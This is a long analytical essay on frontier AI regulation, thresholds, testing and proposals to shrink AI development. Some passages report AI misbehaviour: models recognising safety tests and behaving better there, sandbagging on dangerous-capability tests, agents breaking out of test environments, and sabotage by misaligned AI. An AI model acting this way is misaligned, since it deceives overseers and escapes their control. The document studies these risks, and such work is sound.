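In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the government's steps amount to de facto licensing. No single step created a licence, in his view, but together they let the government decide which standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 only two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and waited for the government's approval before releasing the model widely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the political right.

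The label is open to dispute, since the order expressly disclaims licensing. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. Companies such as Meta may also never have to submit a model. But refusing is risky for the companies that the framework does affect. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that bypassing the review would be dangerous, especially if safety concerns emerged later.

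For these companies the arrangement works much like a licence, but without an applicant's usual rights to read the criteria, learn the reasons for a refusal and appeal. Conner worries that a president could secretly favour a company in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that officials could demand control over models' answers.

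The framework also has weaknesses as a safety policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if officials define the covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short to find the risks. The framework's test concerns hacking, so a model unusually good at designing germs could go unreviewed.

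Congress could provide clearer authority. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that a mandatory licensing scheme would need a basis in an existing or new statute. Export-control law gave the Commerce Department a power it could use against Anthropic, but that law is meant to control who obtains a technology and contains no procedure for testing whether an AI model is safe.

### Testing AI like aircraft

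Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a procedure in June 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains why he previously supported only transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024 he expected serious dangers, but nobody knew what form they would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. This is Collingridge's dilemma. Amodei saw transparency as a way to gather the missing evidence. He now thinks the evidence is strong enough for binding rules, chiefly because of what Mythos can do.

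His model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Developers of models above a compute threshold would have to submit them to independent tests for four dangers:

- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of human control;
- automated research that could accelerate the other three.

A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, would do the testing. The government could block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks, but only on these four grounds and with protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to guard their models against theft and promptly report serious incidents. Amodei expects that governments may later need stricter rules if AI comes to resemble material for nuclear weapons more than aircraft. He proposed further legislation in essays that autumn.

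The comparison with aviation works best for dangers that begin once customers can use a model. An aircraft in its hangar endangers few people, but an AI model can escape or speed up dangerous research before its release. The power to block a release does little to prevent this unless testing starts during development and the rules also cover internal use.

The table compares Amodei's proposal with three arrangements that already exist.

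| Arrangement | Trigger | Main duties | Authority | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | Evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | AI Office | Fine of 3% of turnover, or withdrawal from the market |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with more duties for large companies | Publish a safety plan, report incidents | State emergency office and attorney general | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
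| US federal framework | Hacking ability, as judged by the NSA | Voluntary access for up to 30 days before release to partners | Several security agencies | None in the order, but the government has used export controls |
| Amodei's proposal | A compute threshold | Independent tests for four dangers, security, incident reports | An agency or authorised private testers | Blocking or reversing a release |

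### Can the rules keep up?

Critics point out that legislation takes years while AI changes in months. The AI Act is evidence for this view, since the Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until two years after the Act entered into force. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), the computing power of the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, which would be sixteenfold over those two years.

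Legislators can reduce the delay by setting out the authority and its powers in the law and leaving technical details to officials, who can revise them faster. The Commission can already amend the Act's compute threshold in this way. In the American case, Anthropic disabled both models on the day it received its instructions, which shows how quickly a government can act when it has such a power. But the case also shows that companies can't plan for rules that officials invent as they go along.

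Compute thresholds, by contrast, become outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed falls at least threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 operations in 2024 would take about 10^24 in 2026, far below the EU's threshold. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) adds that developers can also make small models more capable through distillation, or training them on the outputs of larger ones.

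At the same time, computing power gets cheaper, so more companies can afford to exceed a fixed threshold. The two trends require opposite corrections. Regulators have to raise the threshold to cover only the leading models but lower it to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, so no single threshold can do both.

Compute is still a useful first filter because a developer knows roughly how much a model will use before training starts, but nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists. A regulator can then use capability tests to catch smaller models that are dangerous and exempt larger ones that aren't. The AI Act allows some of this, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. But the Commission has to know about the model first, and a company that trains a small, dangerous model may not draw attention to it.

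### Who gains from the rules, and who leaves?

Regulation can help large companies by burdening their smaller competitors more heavily. If testing and paperwork cost €10 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company that earns €100 million, but only 0.01% for one that earns €100 billion. Suspicion is therefore reasonable when the head of a leading developer asks for such rules.

Lawmakers have tried to prevent this by exempting small companies. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) noted that only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk, and California reserves its heaviest duties for large companies. The American federal framework even puts the leading companies at a disadvantage, because their competitors can release open models without review. However, the exemptions will protect fewer small companies if computing power becomes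 cheaper and the thresholds stay the same.

A subtler danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Christoph notes that few independent experts are qualified to evaluate frontier models, so regulators may depend on developers for staff, information and even the design of the tests. The private testers in Amodei's proposal could have a similar problem, because if developers choose and pay them, a lenient tester will attract more customers than a strict one. Government inspectors would have to check the testers' work closely, for example by repeating some of the tests.

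Strict rules may also drive development abroad or help foreign competitors. RANE (2026), a firm that advises companies on risk, warned that the American restrictions could slow innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models. This is a serious objection to the June directive, which stopped one American company from selling its models while its foreign competitors kept selling theirs.

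The objection that companies will relocate has less force against the AI Act, because a company that moves its laboratory out of Europe still has to comply if it wants European customers. It might also find it cheaper to add the same safeguards everywhere than to maintain a separate European version, which would also benefit people outside Europe. But a developer that doesn't need the European market can ignore the Act, and an engineered pandemic that started elsewhere would still reach Europe. National rules can't close this gap without an international agreement.

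### Present harms and future ones

Some researchers reject the emphasis on catastrophe. When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that hypothetical dangers were distracting people from harm AI was already causing. They mentioned exploited workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. Legislators and regulators have limited time, so attention to one kind of harm could well leave less for another.

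OPI, the Greek copyright organisation, reports that the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps employers choose between job applicants, to 2027 and 2028. The rules for frontier models took effect on time. Christoph says the high-risk rules were delayed because the technical standards that companies would need were not ready, although it looks as if the frontier rules crowded them out.

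The EU also acted against some present harms. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse. In January, the Commission opened an investigation of X under a different law over such images from its Grok tool. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, so the AI Office's work on frontier models need not take staff away from that supervision.

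Druzin and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that existing laws deal with privacy, discrimination and consumer safety but neglect the risk of human extinction. This complaint was fairer when they wrote it, before the Commission could enforce its rules on systemic risk, but no court or regulator has yet established how far those rules reach.

### A duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues also argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They start with the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law. It holds that states should not postpone preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain when delay could have irreversible consequences. They combine this principle with the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect lives as well as refrain from taking them. Druzin and colleagues conclude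 that states must act before they have proof, because extinction would be irreversible and experts generally accept that the risk is above zero.

The first step is open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues treat precaution as a general principle of international law, but acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about its exact content. Many other technologies also carry a nonzero risk of extinction, so the argument needs a way to decide how much risk creates a duty.

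Even a clear duty would leave states a wide choice of measures. One government might consider transparency laws sufficient, while another might conclude that only a halt would protect life. Supporters of acceleration could also appeal to the right to life, because the deaths of people waiting for a medicine that AI would have provided are irreversible too.

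## From 2023 to 2026: anticipating dangers and preparing for them

A government can take precautions without deciding how fast AI should develop. It can try to foresee a danger, decide in advance how to respond when it appears, and strengthen society against any harm that isn't prevented.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) recommended policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. People who expect superintelligence in three years and people who expect it in thirty can both accept such a policy, since the second group thinks it will not apply for decades. Until such laws existed, Bengio and his co-authors wanted companies to publish "if-then" commitments stating which safety measures they would take if tests found particular dangerous abilities. They also asked large technology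 companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, from SCAI, a conference in Singapore, also recommends agreeing on warning signs beforehand, including job losses and lawsuits as well as computing power, so that people do not get used to a slowly worsening problem. The Collingridge dilemma applies again, because whoever sets a threshold early has to guess what the danger will look like.

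### From threshold to safeguard at Anthropic

Anthropic published its framework for catastrophic risks in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since July. It sets four thresholds and, for each one, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do.

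| Threshold | What AI could do | Anthropic's own plan | What every developer should be able to argue convincingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Filters on dangerous conversations, vetted access, rewards for finding weaknesses, protection against theft | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
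| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses, and advice to policymakers on early detection | The same holds for well-funded groups |
| Misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that irreversibly makes a later catastrophe more likely | Published evidence on abilities, behaviour and monitoring | AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
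| Automated research | Replace Anthropic's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Records of all critical development work, ambitious security research, outside review | Neither states, nor insiders up to the chief executive, nor the AI itself could readily cause a catastrophe |

When the process runs smoothly, as it did for the first threshold, Anthropic tests a new model, judges whether it has crossed the threshold and chooses safeguards to match. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports the result for September. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, but could not replace the experts needed to make a new one. It therefore released Fable, with extra safeguards, to everyone and restricted Mythos, which has fewer, to vetted users.

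Safeguards can fail without anybody noticing. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points to a gap in Anthropic's filters that lasted eleven months and that the company disclosed only in August 2026.

### A threshold without a stop

The fourth threshold is harder to apply because it concerns the speed of the whole company's progress. Anthropic counts a doubling as two years of normal progress in one. If better methods and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective each year, a doubled pace would make it 81 times as effective in a year (nine times nine), rather than 18 times. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

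In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the acceleration was still below a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

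On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Forecasting makes sense here because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can hardly check the forecast. Zinner points out that the company did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

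Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and now commits to delay in only two situations involving models above the fourth threshold. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a convincing case for safety and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" pausing.

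Anthropic's reason is the familiar one that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, but noted that Anthropic had always been free to revise them. That defence also shows how little an if-then commitment is worth when the company that made it can change both the condition and the response. In July, for example, Anthropic specified that it would not consider the fourth threshold crossed if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. There is a reasonable argument for this, since such a trend might continue, but an independent regulator would be better placed to make it.

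### A trial with 153 novices

A threshold is only as reliable as the tests used to tell whether a model has crossed it. Many tests for biological danger consist of written questions, and leading models outperform experts on some of these tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the models' knowledge helps beginners do hands-on laboratory work.

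They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the experiment was a harmless research tool. Nobody gave them instructions for the procedures. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

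The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without, though chance could explain even that gap. People with AI also tended to get further in each task. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.6 times.

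Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach a beginner more than reading about how to do it. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not know enough to spot these mistakes.

The trial does not show that the models were harmless. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of participants to succeed without AI and 40% with it, but so few succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with such low success rates would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The experiment left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. But a determined group might include trained biologists, who can ask better questions and recognise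 bad answers.

The trial is also limited because participants finished in August 2025, and developers had released better models by the time the results appeared in February 2026. In May 2025, before such evidence was available, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make weapons. The trial suggests that this was early, at least for beginners working alone. But erring on the early side was sensible, because an unnecessary filter inconveniences some legitimate biologists, while a missing one could contribute to a pandemic.

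### When a model recognises the test

Biology trials measure what people can do with a model, while other tests measure how a model behaves when it has an opportunity to deceive its developer or break a rule. These behavioural tests are becoming less reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026) summarises evidence that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. Newer models do so more often than older ones.

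A model's ability to recognise tests can have a large effect on its scores. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 5% of real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the tests, its developer will measure a rate of 1%. If the next version recognises 96% of them, the measured rate will fall to 0.2%, a fivefold improvement, although the model's conduct in real use has not changed.

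A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and the developer would then choose safeguards that are too weak. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Developers can make tests more realistic, monitor what models do in actual use, or study a model's internal workings for signs that it is treating a task as a test. Monitoring avoids the problem of artificial tests but finds misbehaviour only after it has happened.

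Even without deception, tests are better at revealing a danger than at excluding one. Bengio and colleagues explained in 2024 that a model that fails to perform a dangerous task in a test may succeed in a slightly different setting, or after further training. They concluded that developers should carry the burden of proof by presenting a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their system will not cross certain lines, as companies do in aviation. If the evidence is ambiguous, a developer that must prove safety has to hold the model back, whereas a regulator that must prove danger has to let it through. As long as nobody knows how to prove safety, this form of anticipation also slows development.

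### AI 2027 and the forecasters

Tests measure models that already exist, so anyone who wants more warning has to forecast. The best-known attempt is AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. They extrapolated trends in computing power and in the length of the tasks that AI can complete, used war games to explore possible crises, and wrote the result as a month-by-month story about a fictional American company. In early 2027, the company's AI becomes better at programming than the best humans. It then speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI and leads to superintelligence within a year. In one ending, the company races on and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control.

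A scenario this detailed is almost certainly wrong somewhere, but the detail lets readers check it against events. At first, the scenario's timeline looked too fast. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's group published a new mathematical model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than its earlier model had. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it judged that measurable progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as in the scenario.

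By November 2026, the comparison with AI 2027 had reversed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. He considers this several months ahead of AI 2027. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

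Whether faster research leads to an explosion depends on how quickly further progress gets harder. If the first step of progress takes 12 months and every step doubles the speed of research, the second step takes six months, the third takes three, and the whole series is over within two years, however many steps it has. But if each step also requires twice as much research as the one before, every step takes 12 months and there is no explosion. According to Mowshowitz, METR had found no strong sign of such diminishing returns, though a few months of acceleration at one company are little to extrapolate from.

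Within a year, the same scenario went from looking several years too early to looking slightly late. For planning, that change matters more than how accurate the scenario finally proves to be. A government that had matched its preparations to one expected date would have had to revise them twice, which is a good reason to tie measures to observed capabilities and to prepare for the early dates.

### A common body of evidence

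Forecasters and companies each have their own view of the danger, and governments need a starting point they can all accept. The countries that attended the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to provide one. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) explain that more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition and had full control over its content.

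The experts concluded in February 2026 that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. Fattahi cites their findings that AI agents had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions and that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the experts thought the risks were hard to manage because new abilities arrive unpredictably, researchers understand too little about how models work, and companies have commercial reasons to be secretive.

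The report contains no policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes. This probably helps governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same evidence, but it also means that nobody has to act on the findings. A large report also goes out of date quickly. Two months after this one appeared, Anthropic announced Mythos, and that summer, AI agents broke out of their test environments. Shorter updates would help, if developers gave the experts access to their unreleased models.

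### Defences for what gets through

Societal resilience limits the harm when safeguards fail, and its great advantage is that it works without the developer's cooperation. A hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or none at all.

Computer security offers the clearest recent example. When Anthropic found that Mythos was unusually good at discovering software flaws, it first limited access to organisations such as the US government. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that the company then released a version with safeguards for wider use in June. This gave defenders about two months to find and repair flaws before many other people had a comparable tool. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, which tests its models for such dangers, also offers to check open-source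 maintainers' software for flaws. However, the head start protects only organisations that install the repairs, and a small hospital may not have anyone to do so.

The air filters and wastewater monitoring that Vitalik Buterin favours would help against pandemics whether the germ came from nature, a laboratory accident or an attacker with AI. Society would benefit from them even if fears about AI proved exaggerated. But they take years to build and need steady funding, so governments have to pay for them before an emergency. Under its second threshold, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them.

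In early 2026 the evidence pointed to fewer entry-level jobs in creative professions but not to a fall in total employment, heise online reports. Governments could prepare for a worse economic shock with measures that start automatically. The United States already extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level, which is an if-then commitment with the force of law. But employers pay for most of these benefits through taxes on wages. If AI replaced workers permanently, more people would need support while revenue from wage taxes fell, so governments would need another source of revenue, such as taxes on profits or computing power.

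If three defences each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past them all. But if the same ability defeats all three, one in ten gets through, and more capable AI makes such shared failures more likely. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI will eventually be able to get around defences that humans build, and that people will have to learn to make AI safe before they can rely on it to defend them. Resilience is therefore most dependable against accidents and against misuse of moderately capable systems, and offers much less protection from a superintelligence.

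### Could safety make the disaster worse?

All these methods assume that preventing failures is good. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne challenge that assumption in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so she would die instead of breaking an ankle.

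Their argument about AI has four premises.

1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure, because they postpone the failure while AI continues to improve.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

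It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a puzzle and invite readers to say which premise is false.

Optimists deny the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety takes a precision that destruction doesn't require. Even if protection and danger grew at the same rate, chance fluctuations would sometimes put danger ahead, and the later this happened, the more harm it would do. Others reject the second premise because better defences could limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues accept that such defences can be worthwhile, but doubt that anyone could contain the damage from a very powerful system, and note that defences may also encourage developers to go further.

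The argument can hold even if a larger disaster is not certain. Suppose AI without safeguards will soon cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people. Safeguards would prevent it but leave some chance of a later disaster that kills a million. Counting only the first disaster in each case, safeguards increase the expected number of deaths if that chance is above 1%.

The argument's weak point is that it counts only the first failure, and a third group of replies concentrates on this. Unlike a climber who falls back to the ground, developers who cause a disaster keep their chips and their knowledge, so the larger disaster remains possible after the smaller one. In the example, going without safeguards leads to fewer expected deaths only if the early disaster makes the later one more than a percentage point less likely than it would be with safeguards. The early disaster might do so by frightening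 governments into a ban, as some opponents of AI hope, but it could also frighten them into racing for military control of the technology. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their reasoning applies again to each new climb, but this works only if each climb starts from the bottom.

Their argument is more persuasive against particular kinds of safety work than against all of it. A safeguard resembles the chalk if its main effect is to let a developer sell a more powerful model, whereas a commitment to stop at a threshold limits the height of the climb. Anthropic made its framework more like the chalk when it gave up its original promise to pause. Cappelen and his co-authors themselves suggest that policymakers who accept the argument might ban some kinds of AI research or restrict hardware.

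## From 2021 to 2026: proposals to decrease the technology and the economy behind it

Proposals to decrease AI take three forms that people often confuse. The first, economic degrowth, would reduce total production and consumption in rich countries. The second would eliminate the physical means of advanced AI, including specialised chips that already exist, the factories that make them and the largest data centres. The third would limit automation by restricting which jobs and decisions people hand over to machines.

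| Form of decrease | What would shrink | What could carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Economic degrowth | Production and consumption in rich countries | A well-funded AI project in a smaller economy |
| Removing the physical means | AI chips, chip factories and large data centres | Growth in the rest of the economy |
| Limiting automation | The work that AI does | Research on more powerful models |

An economy that shrank by 2% a year would still be 82% of its original size after ten years, and could easily pay for frontier models. Degrowth would therefore make AI safer only if it heavily cut spending on AI itself or changed companies' reasons for building it.

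### A question that researchers rarely asked

In 2021 Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at existential risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge, criticised their own field in *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the field's leading writers attributed most extinction risk to new technologies but rarely asked how to stop any of them. These writers treated stopping as infeasible or undesirable, and Cremer and Kemp found no convincing analysis to support this.

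The field preferred differential technological development. Besides the familiar problem of knowing in advance which technologies are dangerous, Cremer and Kemp objected that people would have to speed up some technologies and slow down others across the world, even though these depend on one another. They saw no reason to think this would be easier than a ban. They also noticed that researchers were often willing to stop experiments on dangerous viruses but not research on AI. They suggested this might be because advanced AI is central to the future many of these researchers hope for.

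Cremer and Kemp's main precedent is weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention prohibited the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research. This is a weak precedent for AI, because rainmaking was unreliable and unlikely to make anyone very rich. Cremer and Kemp show that the case against bans was weaker than the field assumed, but they don't explain how a ban on AI would work.

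In the online discussion of *Democratising Risk*, readers disagreed about whether the paper took a degrowth position. One complained of "arguments for degrowth", and another replied that the paper never mentions economic growth. A third pointed to a passage saying that for people who value virtue, freedom or equality, "it is unclear why a long-term future ...". This reader took such a future to mean that nearly half of all children would die. Others answered that opposing a particular technology is different from opposing growth. Many places, for example, forbid their governments to use facial recognition out of concern for civil liberties.

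The paper supports the second reading. The remark about industrialisation illustrates how ideas of humanity's "potential" depend on values, and elsewhere Cremer and Kemp welcome new technology to protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes. Their position is closer to Bill Joy's relinquishment than to degrowth. However, they reject the view that a permanent end to technological progress would automatically be a catastrophe, and many supporters of degrowth would agree.

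### The economic alignment problem

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue for a different economy. AI researchers use "alignment problem" for the difficulty of making AI behave as people intend. O'Neill and colleagues think the economy has a similar problem, because it pursues growth instead of human wellbeing and a stable environment. They expect AI built in such an economy to serve growth too.

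They describe several ways this could lead to disaster. Companies that compete for profits, data and market share have reason to put speed before safety. If developers train AI to pursue endless growth, a superintelligence might treat people as resources to use up. AI could also cause mass unemployment and concentrate wealth, while misinformation weakens the institutions that oversee safety. Greater efficiency might not protect the environment, because people produce and consume more when production gets cheaper, which is known as the rebound effect. If AI halved the energy needed to make a product and people then bought three times as many, energy use would rise by half.

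The argument about competition is the most convincing of these. Anthropic, for instance, gave up its promise to pause partly because its competitors might not stop. But governments built nuclear weapons without expecting a profit, so a race between states could continue even if their economies no longer pursued growth.

The idea that developers will train AI to pursue growth is weaker. Developers train models to predict text, complete tasks and satisfy users, and nobody needs to give a model the goal of raising national income. The AI researcher David Krueger describes a more plausible version in an interview with Mattila, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* He thinks companies may deliberately build systems that ruthlessly maximise profit, because such systems will outcompete others.

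O'Neill and colleagues also criticise effective accelerationism, more for its faith in markets than for its faith in technology. They argue that accelerationists would leave a 21st-century technology to an 18th-century economic system and neglect the need for new institutions. They use climate change as an example. Renewable energy is already cheaper than fossil fuels, but vested interests and existing economic structures keep countries burning coal and oil, and more intelligence would not remove these obstacles by itself. However, cheap solar panels have made the politics of climate change easier, so the example also partly supports the accelerationists.

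### Enough instead of more

O'Neill and colleagues call their alternative "post-growth", a term that covers degrowth and other proposals to stop pursuing economic growth in rich countries. Its central idea is satisficing, which means meeting several needs well enough without pushing any single goal to an extreme. The economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" diagram applies this to a whole economy. The inner ring marks the minimum everyone needs, the outer ring marks the planet's limits, and a good economy stays between them. O'Neill and colleagues find it harder to imagine a disaster from an AI that aims for this space than from one that maximises output.

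A satisficing AI could still be dangerous, because it might keep gathering resources to become more certain that it had met every target. Developers would also need a reliable way to make a system adopt the goal they chose, a technical problem that nobody has solved.

To prevent the rebound effect, O'Neill and colleagues suggest limits on data centres' energy use, budgets for computing power, and high taxes on resource-intensive uses of AI. An energy limit protects the climate better than it protects people from dangerous models. According to O'Neill and colleagues' data, the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware doubles about every 23 months. If all hardware improved at this rate, the limit would have to fall by about 31% a year to keep computing power constant. If better training methods also cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, it would have to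 fall by about 77% a year to keep capabilities constant.

These proposals would also change who owns AI. The main laboratories could become non-profits under collective ownership, or states could nationalise them or replace them with an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Non-profit status alone may not be enough. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 but created a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money for computing. An international laboratory would end the race only if its members closed their own projects.

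Favouring tools over agents is the remedy that most directly addresses loss of control. O'Neill and colleagues would prioritise specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, over systems that make decisions for people. They draw on Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. A government could adopt this policy as easily in a growing economy as in a shrinking one.

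It is also hard to reconcile with some of their other hopes. They suggest that AGI might one day help societies allocate goods by need instead of price, and they want gains from AI to pay for guaranteed jobs in fields such as education and mental health, so they would redirect AI at least as much as shrink it. They do not estimate how much a post-growth economy would reduce the risk, although they propose using ecological models of the economy to study AI scenarios.

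### Taking away the chips

Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that one simple way to stop the race to superintelligence would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that produce them. This was his answer to people who say that if America stops, China will build superintelligence anyway. Krueger helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment* and to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, which he left partly because he thought its work inadequate.

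Like Gwern Branwen's earlier idea, the proposal relies on chip factories being few and hard to hide. *We need a hardware moratorium now* compares the supply chain for AI chips to that of uranium. Nvidia in the United States designs the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that governments could prevent secret production by monitoring a few key suppliers.

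Stopping chip production would not be enough to decrease AI. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, developers could get 27 times as much out of the same chips after three years. Krueger would therefore also remove the giant data centres and recent chips. O'Neill and colleagues' data show that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubled about every ten months between 2019 and 2024. At that rate, waiting 20 months would make the task harder, because a government would have to deal with four times as much computing power.

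Mattila objects that enforcement would give governments extraordinary power over information and private business. He argues that AI is ultimately code, so controls might violate the American constitution's protection of free speech. He also expects heavy regulation to favour the companies with the best political connections.

Krueger replied that the alternatives are worse. Governments could let everyone use AI freely and hope it is safe, or they could allow dangerous AI to exist and try to control its use. He thinks the second option would take unprecedented surveillance, because within about a year a version tends to appear that anyone can download and run on their own computer. If governments instead removed the means of producing advanced AI, they would not need to watch everyone, and people could keep their ordinary computers and phones.

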